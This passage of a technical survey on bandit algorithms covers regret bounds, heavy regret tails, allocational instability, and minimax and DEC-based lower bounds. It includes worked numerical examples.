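With ten arms and a million rounds, the algorithm switches to the MOSS index after ten plays of an arm. For the three treatments that cure 70, 60 and 40 per cent of patients, the 60 per cent treatment needs about $44\log T$ trials, and the threshold does not reach that number until $T$ is about $4\times10^{16}$. At any realistic horizon, the MOSS index therefore determines most of the exploration. This makes little difference here, because the MOSS index leads to about $50\log T$ trials, but that index wastes more trials when rewards vary little. The simulations in *KL-UCB-switch*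 use an empirically tuned version of the algorithm.

Both algorithms need to know $T$. The usual workaround is to guess a horizon and restart with a longer one whenever it runs out. But regret of order $\sqrt T$ calls for guesses that double each time, while regret of order $\log T$ calls for guesses that grow like $2^{2^r}$ in the number of restarts $r$. Restarting also multiplies the constant in front of $\log T$. *KL-UCB-switch* therefore replaces $T$ with the current round in both indices and adds a little exploration, which preserves both kinds of optimality.

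### Without a model of the rewards

Zhang (2026), in *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret...*, drops the assumption that a fixed model generates the data. In this *adversarial* setting, the environment can choose any losses between 0 and 1 for the arms in each round, and regret is measured against the best single arm. If that arm's total expected loss is $L^\star$, Zhang's algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{AL^\star}+A$. This is never worse than order $\sqrt{AT}$ when $T\ge A$, and is much better if some arm has a small total loss. With ten arms, a million rounds and $L^\star=10{,}000$, the leading term is about 316 without constants, compared with 3,162 for $\sqrt{AT}$. If the losses are independent draws from fixed distributions with a unique best arm, the same algorithm has regret of order $\sum_j\log T/\Delta_j$, which matches the form of the Lai-Robbins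 bound but not its constant. The algorithm does not need to know $T$ or $L^\star$.

It builds on a standard method that weighs each arm's estimated total loss against an entropy term, which keeps the playing probabilities spread out. In the usual analysis, a loss on an arm with probability $x$ adds up to $\sqrt x$ to the bound but only $x$ to the learner's expected loss. The ratio of $\sqrt x$ to $x$ has no upper limit for rarely played arms, so the bound cannot scale with the learner's actual losses. Zhang changes the probabilities slightly, reducing very small ones to zero, and adjusts the loss estimates to match. The weight on the entropy term then grows with the losses the learner has observed instead of with the number of rounds.

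### Rare runs with enormous regret

All these guarantees concern expected regret. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that an algorithm that attains the Lai-Robbins limit must have a very heavy-tailed regret distribution.

Suppose arm 1 has mean $\mu_1$ and arm 2 a lower mean $\mu_2$. Consider another model in which the mean of arm 1 is $z$, well below $\mu_2$. An algorithm that attains the limit plays arm 1 only about $\log T/\mathrm{kl}(z,\mu_2)$ times there, and each play provides $\mathrm{kl}(z,\mu_1)$ of evidence against the true model. The total evidence is therefore $\log T$ times the ratio of the two divergences, and a change of measure shows that the same kind of run occurs under the true model with probability of at least about

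$$T^{-\mathrm{kl}(z,\mu_1)/\mathrm{kl}(z,\mu_2)}.$$

For Gaussian rewards the exponent is $-\big((\mu_1-z)/(\mu_2-z)\big)^2$, which approaches $-1$ as $z$ decreases. So the algorithm plays the inferior arm almost all the time with probability about $1/T$. The probability cannot be much larger, since expected regret would then exceed $\log T$. More generally, Fan and Glynn prove that regret exceeds $x$ with probability about $1/x$, for $x$ from any small power of $T$ up to a fixed fraction of $T$. Here "about" means that the ratio of the logarithms of the two quantities tends to 1.

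The tail is lighter for discrete rewards with a lowest possible value. For two treatments that cure 70 and 60 per cent of patients, the exponent under KL-UCB is $-1.31$ instead of $-1$, but it approaches $-1$ as the cure rates get closer.

In such a run, the best arm typically gives poor rewards in its first few plays, and the algorithm then nearly stops playing it. This takes only about $\log T$ unlucky rewards, so its probability is a negative power of $T$. An inferior arm would need a number of lucky rewards proportional to $T$ to look best over the whole run, which is exponentially unlikely.

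On Gaussian bandits, the average squared regret of algorithms that attain the Lai-Robbins limit grows roughly like $T$ or faster, so the standard deviation of their regret is at least of order $\sqrt T$, while the mean is of order $\log T$. These algorithms therefore cannot satisfy the second-moment condition in Wagenmaker and Foster's lower bound on regret.

Optimised algorithms are also sensitive to wrong assumptions. Fan and Glynn show that if KL-UCB assumes too small a variance for the best arm's Gaussian rewards, its expected regret can grow like a power of $T$, and that rewards correlated over time have a similar effect. Roughly, if the true variance is twice the assumed one, each unlucky run provides only half the evidence that the algorithm calculates, so the probability of such a run rises from about $1/T$ to $1/\sqrt T$ and the expected regret rises to order $\sqrt T$.

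Exploring $1+b$ times as much makes the tail of the regret distribution lighter, changing its exponent from $-1$ to $-(1+b)$ or lower, and multiplies the leading term of the expected regret by only about $1+b$.

### Unstable allocations

Minimax optimality also makes the number of times each arm is played vary between runs, most of all when the arms are nearly equal. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Bandit Allocational Instability*, ran Thompson sampling 20,000 times on two identical arms, each with success probability 0.5, for 5,000 rounds. The number of plays of the first arm ranged from almost 0 to almost 5,000. This variation does not affect regret, but it matters to creators on a video platform if the algorithm decides how much traffic each of them gets.

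Chen and Lu prove that for every algorithm with sublinear worst-case regret $R$, the largest standard deviation $S$ of an arm's number of plays satisfies

$$R\cdot S\ \ge\ c\,T^{3/2}$$

for a constant $c>0$ and large $T$, if the algorithm treats identical arms alike and plays each arm at least once in expectation. With $R$ of order $\sqrt T$, $S$ has to be of order $T$, the largest possible.

The proof idea is simplest with two Gaussian arms. Let $g(\Delta)$ be the expected number of plays of the worse arm when the gap is $\Delta$. By symmetry $g(0)=T/2$, and since $\Delta\,g(\Delta)\le R$, $g(8R/T)\le T/8$. With $g(\Delta)$ plays of the worse arm, a learner cannot reliably distinguish the gap $\Delta$ from $\Delta+1/\sqrt{g(\Delta)}$. Under the gap $\Delta$, it must therefore sometimes play as if the gap were the larger one, so the number of plays varies by about the difference between the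 two values of $g$. Each such step in the gap is at least $1/\sqrt T$ wide, so at most about $8R/\sqrt T$ steps are needed to go from 0 to $8R/T$. Since $g$ falls by at least $3T/8$ over this range, it must fall by order $T^{3/2}/R$ in at least one step.

Reducing variability requires much more regret. For $S$ to be of order $T^{3/4}$, $R$ must also be of order $T^{3/4}$, which over a million rounds is about 32,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. A version of UCB1 with a larger, adjustable bonus attains every such combination up to logarithmic factors. Chen and Lu contrast this with heavy regret tails, which can be removed by increasing regret by a constant or logarithmic factor.

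The variability also complicates statistics on the collected data. A doctor who has used a bandit algorithm may want a confidence interval for each treatment's cure rate. The standard interval is valid for large samples if the algorithm is *stable*, which means that the number of plays of each arm, divided by some non-random number that grows with $T$, tends to 1. UCB1 is stable, but *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* proves that MOSS, KL-UCB++, KL-UCB-switch and several related algorithms are not. In its simulations, the averages do not follow the normal distribution. Chen and Lu's theorem shows that no algorithm can be both stable and minimax optimal, a question the paper had left open.

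UCB1 has worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so the theorem still implies a standard deviation of at least order $T/\sqrt{\log T}$. As a fraction of $T$, this lower bound tends to zero very slowly.

### A worst-case rate instead of consistency

Unlike consistency, a limit on worst-case regret can give a lower bound at a particular $T$. The textbook *Bandit algorithms* has a theorem of this kind for Gaussian rewards with variance 1. It assumes that the algorithm's regret is at most $CT^p$ on every model in which the mean of each arm $j$ lies between its true value and $2\Delta_j$ above it. Then, for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1,

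$$\mathrm{Reg}_M(T)\ \ge\ \frac{2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2}\sum_{j}\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{(1-p)\log T+\log(\varepsilon\Delta_j/8C)}{\Delta_j}\Big\},$$

where the sum is over the inferior arms.

The proof applies the fixed-$T$ bound that Balsubramani restates, with $CT^p$ in place of both $R$ and $R'$. The alternative instance raises the mean of arm $j$ by $(1+\varepsilon)\Delta_j$, so that arm $j$ beats the best of the other arms by $\varepsilon\Delta_j$.

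If $p$ can be arbitrarily small, the leading term is the Lai-Robbins bound, and with $p=1/2$ it is half as large. The other logarithm is negative and remains significant until $T$ is very large. In the earlier example, there are ten arms with gaps of 0.1, and regret is at most $\sqrt{10T}$ on the relevant models. With the best choice of $\varepsilon$, the theorem gives a lower bound on regret of about 64 over a million rounds, close to the earlier figure of 62, and 890 over $10^{12}$ rounds. Half the Lai-Robbins expression is 1,243 at the first horizon and 2,487 at the second. The theorem's bound is much weaker, but it is valid at both horizons.

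*Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit* uses the same kind of condition for its gradually changing rewards. If the decisions are points $x$ in a $d$-dimensional cube, every algorithm that attains the worst-case rate has regret of at least

$$c\int_{\Delta(x)>\tau}\frac{dx}{\Delta(x)^{d+1}},\qquad \tau\approx T^{-1/(d+2)}.$$

The exponent $d+1$ comes from counting the places where a better decision could be. In a region where the gap is about $\Delta$, a better decision would require a peak about $\Delta$ wide, because the reward's slope is bounded. A region of volume $v$ has room for about $v/\Delta^d$ such peaks. Ruling out each peak takes about $1/\Delta^2$ plays, each with regret about $\Delta$, so the total regret is about $v/\Delta^{d+1}$.

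The cutoff $\tau$ comes from the worst-case condition. With $p=(d+1)/(d+2)$, the sum $(1-p)\log T+\log\Delta$ from the theorem for finitely many arms is zero at $\Delta=T^{-1/(d+2)}$. For smaller gaps the sum is negative, and the condition does not require any exploration.

The paper's algorithm, PACO, has regret of at most order $\log T$ times an integral similar to the one in the lower bound. PACO's integral treats gaps below a cutoff as equal to the cutoff, which can be far from the lower bound's cutoff. Suppose $d=1$, the reward has a single peak at $x=1/2$ with $\Delta(x)=|x-1/2|$, and the class allows somewhat steeper slopes. At a million rounds, the lower bound's integral covers only gaps above 0.01 and equals 196. PACO's cutoff is about 0.001, and its integral is about 4,000, before the factor $\log T$. The bounds match only where the gap exceeds the larger cutoff. For this function,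 they leave a range from order $T^{1/3}$ to order $\sqrt T\log T$.

### The worst case near the true model

*Local minimax regret* is the smallest regret an algorithm can guarantee on all models in a small neighbourhood of the true one. An algorithm designed for a single model has to perform well on its neighbours too, so the definition does not need a condition on the algorithm's regret across the whole class.

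The idea comes from estimation, where Hájek used it in 1972. In 1991, Donoho and Liu measured the difficulty of estimating a quantity from $n$ observations by how much it can vary among models within a Hellinger distance of about $1/\sqrt n$ of each other. In the DEC game, nature similarly chooses a model that is hard to distinguish from a reference model using the data but has very different consequences.

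For a multi-armed bandit with a fixed gap, the worst case over a shrinking neighbourhood of the true model is too weak a standard. All models close enough to the true one have the same best arm, so always playing that arm gives no regret on any of them. The local worst case is informative when even a tiny change in the model changes the best decision.

This happens in a linear bandit whose decisions form an ellipsoid, the setting of *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2026). The simplest ellipsoid is a ball of radius 1 around the origin. The mean reward of decision $x$ is $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ for an unknown vector $\theta$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The best decision on this ball points in the direction of $\theta$, and its mean reward is the length $B$ of $\theta$.

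In $d+2$ dimensions, Zhang and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, every $T$ and every $\theta$ of length $B$, there is a vector $\theta'$ of the same length on which

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\theta'}(T)\ \ge\ \min\Big\{\frac{\sigma d\sqrt T}{16},\ \frac{BT}{4}\Big\},\qquad \|\theta-\theta'\|^2\le\frac{\sigma dB}{\sqrt T}.$$

An earlier lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ for the ball used only parameters very close to zero, so it left open whether problems with a longer $\theta$ are easier. They are not. The bound becomes smaller only when $B$ is below $\sigma d/(4\sqrt T)$, because there is then little reward to lose. With $d=10$, $\sigma=1$ and a million rounds, this threshold is 0.0025. If $B=1$, then for every $\theta$ there is a parameter within distance 0.1 at which the regret is at least 625.

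The proof tilts $\theta$ slightly in $d$ directions at right angles to it, with either sign in each direction. A learner that stays close to the best decision learns little about these tilts.

A matching algorithm can explore for $n$ rounds and then commit to the best decision under its estimate. Exploration loses about $nB$. If it covers all directions equally, the squared error in $\theta$ is about $\sigma^2d^2/n$. The committed decision is slightly off direction and loses about $\sigma^2d^2/(nB)$ in each round, ignoring constants. The total loss is smallest at $n=\sigma d\sqrt T/B$, where it is of order $\sigma d\sqrt T$ for any $B$. But the best $n$ depends strongly on $B$. In the example it is 10,000 rounds for $B=1$ and 100,000 for $B=0.1$.

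Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, Explore-Explore-Then-Commit, therefore begins with a phase that estimates $B$. Its regret is within a constant factor of the smaller of $BT$ and $\sigma d\sqrt T+dB$, and it is the first algorithm proved minimax optimal for this problem. For fixed $\theta\neq0$ and large $T$, it is also locally minimax optimal, since no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor throughout a shrinking neighbourhood of $\theta$.

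### Making the DEC less pessimistic

*Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* objects to the DEC partly because it lets nature choose models that the data have already made implausible. This affects both the regret bound and the decisions of Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D).

The paper demonstrates this with $A$ arms whose losses are all uniform between 0 and 1, except that the best arm gives a loss of exactly 0 with probability $2\Delta$. No algorithm can learn anything before the first zero, which identifies the best arm. Playing at random until then takes $A/(2\Delta)$ rounds on average and gives a regret of about $A/2$, whatever $\Delta$ and $T$ are. According to the paper's calculation, E2D may keep playing other arms after the first zero, because nature can still choose a model with a different best arm.

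This happens only if the penalty $\gamma$ is below $\Delta$, which is at most $1/2$. E2D's minimax tuning sets $\gamma$ near $\sqrt{AT}$, and at that value E2D also plays the best arm from the first zero on. So the example does not show that E2D fails at its usual setting. E2D's fixed exploration on models with large gaps is stronger evidence for the objection.

The paper's alternative, optimistic information-directed sampling, replaces nature's choice with an average over models. It keeps a weight on each model and updates the weights after every round. A model gains weight if it predicted the observed loss well, and also if its best decision has a low loss. The second adjustment, the optimistic one, keeps the learner from settling on models that underestimate the attainable performance. The learner then minimises its regret minus a multiple of its information, both averaged over the weighted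 models. Because an average is never larger than a maximum, the value of this problem is at most that of the DEC game with the same nominal model. A variant minimises the information ratio, the squared average regret divided by the average information.

For contextual bandits with $A$ actions and $N$ candidate models, the paper proves two bounds on regret:

$$\sqrt{(320A+21)\,T\log N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{(2500A+540)\,L^\star\log N}+(1250A+270)\log N.$$

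Here $L^\star$ is an upper limit on the best policy's total loss, and the learner must know this limit to tune the algorithm for the second bound. If the best policy has zero loss, the second bound does not grow with $T$. But its constants are large. With ten actions and 1,000 models, the second bound is about 88,000 even for $L^\star=0$, while the first bound is about 149,000 over a million rounds.

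These results show that a method related to the DEC can adapt to problems with small losses, but not that it adapts to gaps in the way the Graves-Lai coefficient describes. The paper proves the small-loss improvements only for contextual bandits, and it only conjectures that the averaged measure also gives a lower bound on minimax regret.

Kirschner, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *Regret Minimization via Saddle Point Optimization*, address the tuning of $\gamma$ instead. E2D fixes $\gamma$ in advance from an upper bound on regret, which requires knowledge of $T$ and may lead to too much exploration. Their version, Anytime-E2D, lets nature choose a probability distribution over models, on condition that the average information the learner gains about them is at most $\epsilon^2$. The value of this game for a nominal model $\bar M$ is

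$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\mathsf{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\bar M)+\gamma\epsilon^2\big\},$$

with KL divergence in place of squared Hellinger distance. Solving it therefore also finds the best $\gamma$ for the current estimate. The learner only has to choose $\epsilon$, and for a finite class $\epsilon^2=\log|\mathcal M|/t$ in round $t$ works without knowledge of $T$.

For ordinary bandits, where the DEC is at most $A/\gamma$, the value is at most $2\epsilon\sqrt A$. If the learner knows $T$ and sets $\epsilon^2=\log|\mathcal M|/T$, Kirschner and colleagues' theorem bounds the regret by $4\sqrt{AT\log|\mathcal M|}$.

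Choosing $\gamma$ online helps when the best way to explore depends on the horizon. Kirschner and colleagues consider a linear bandit in $d$ dimensions with one decision that reveals all coordinates of the unknown vector, up to noise. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the regret of Anytime-E2D is at most the smaller of $d\sqrt T$ and $d^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, and the second is smaller when $T<d^4$. With 50 dimensions and a million rounds, the two expressions equal 50,000 and about 37,000. UCB and Thompson sampling do not achieve this improvement because they soon stop making the revealing decision, as they do with pure B in the treatment example. E2D with a fixed $\gamma$ can achieve it, but only for a horizon chosen in advance.

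Anytime-E2D's guarantee is still worst-case, since it depends on the largest value of the game over all nominal models. Considering only nominal models with one clearly best arm would not help in ordinary bandits, because nature can still raise any other arm above it. The value of the game therefore remains of order $A/\gamma$, however large the gap.
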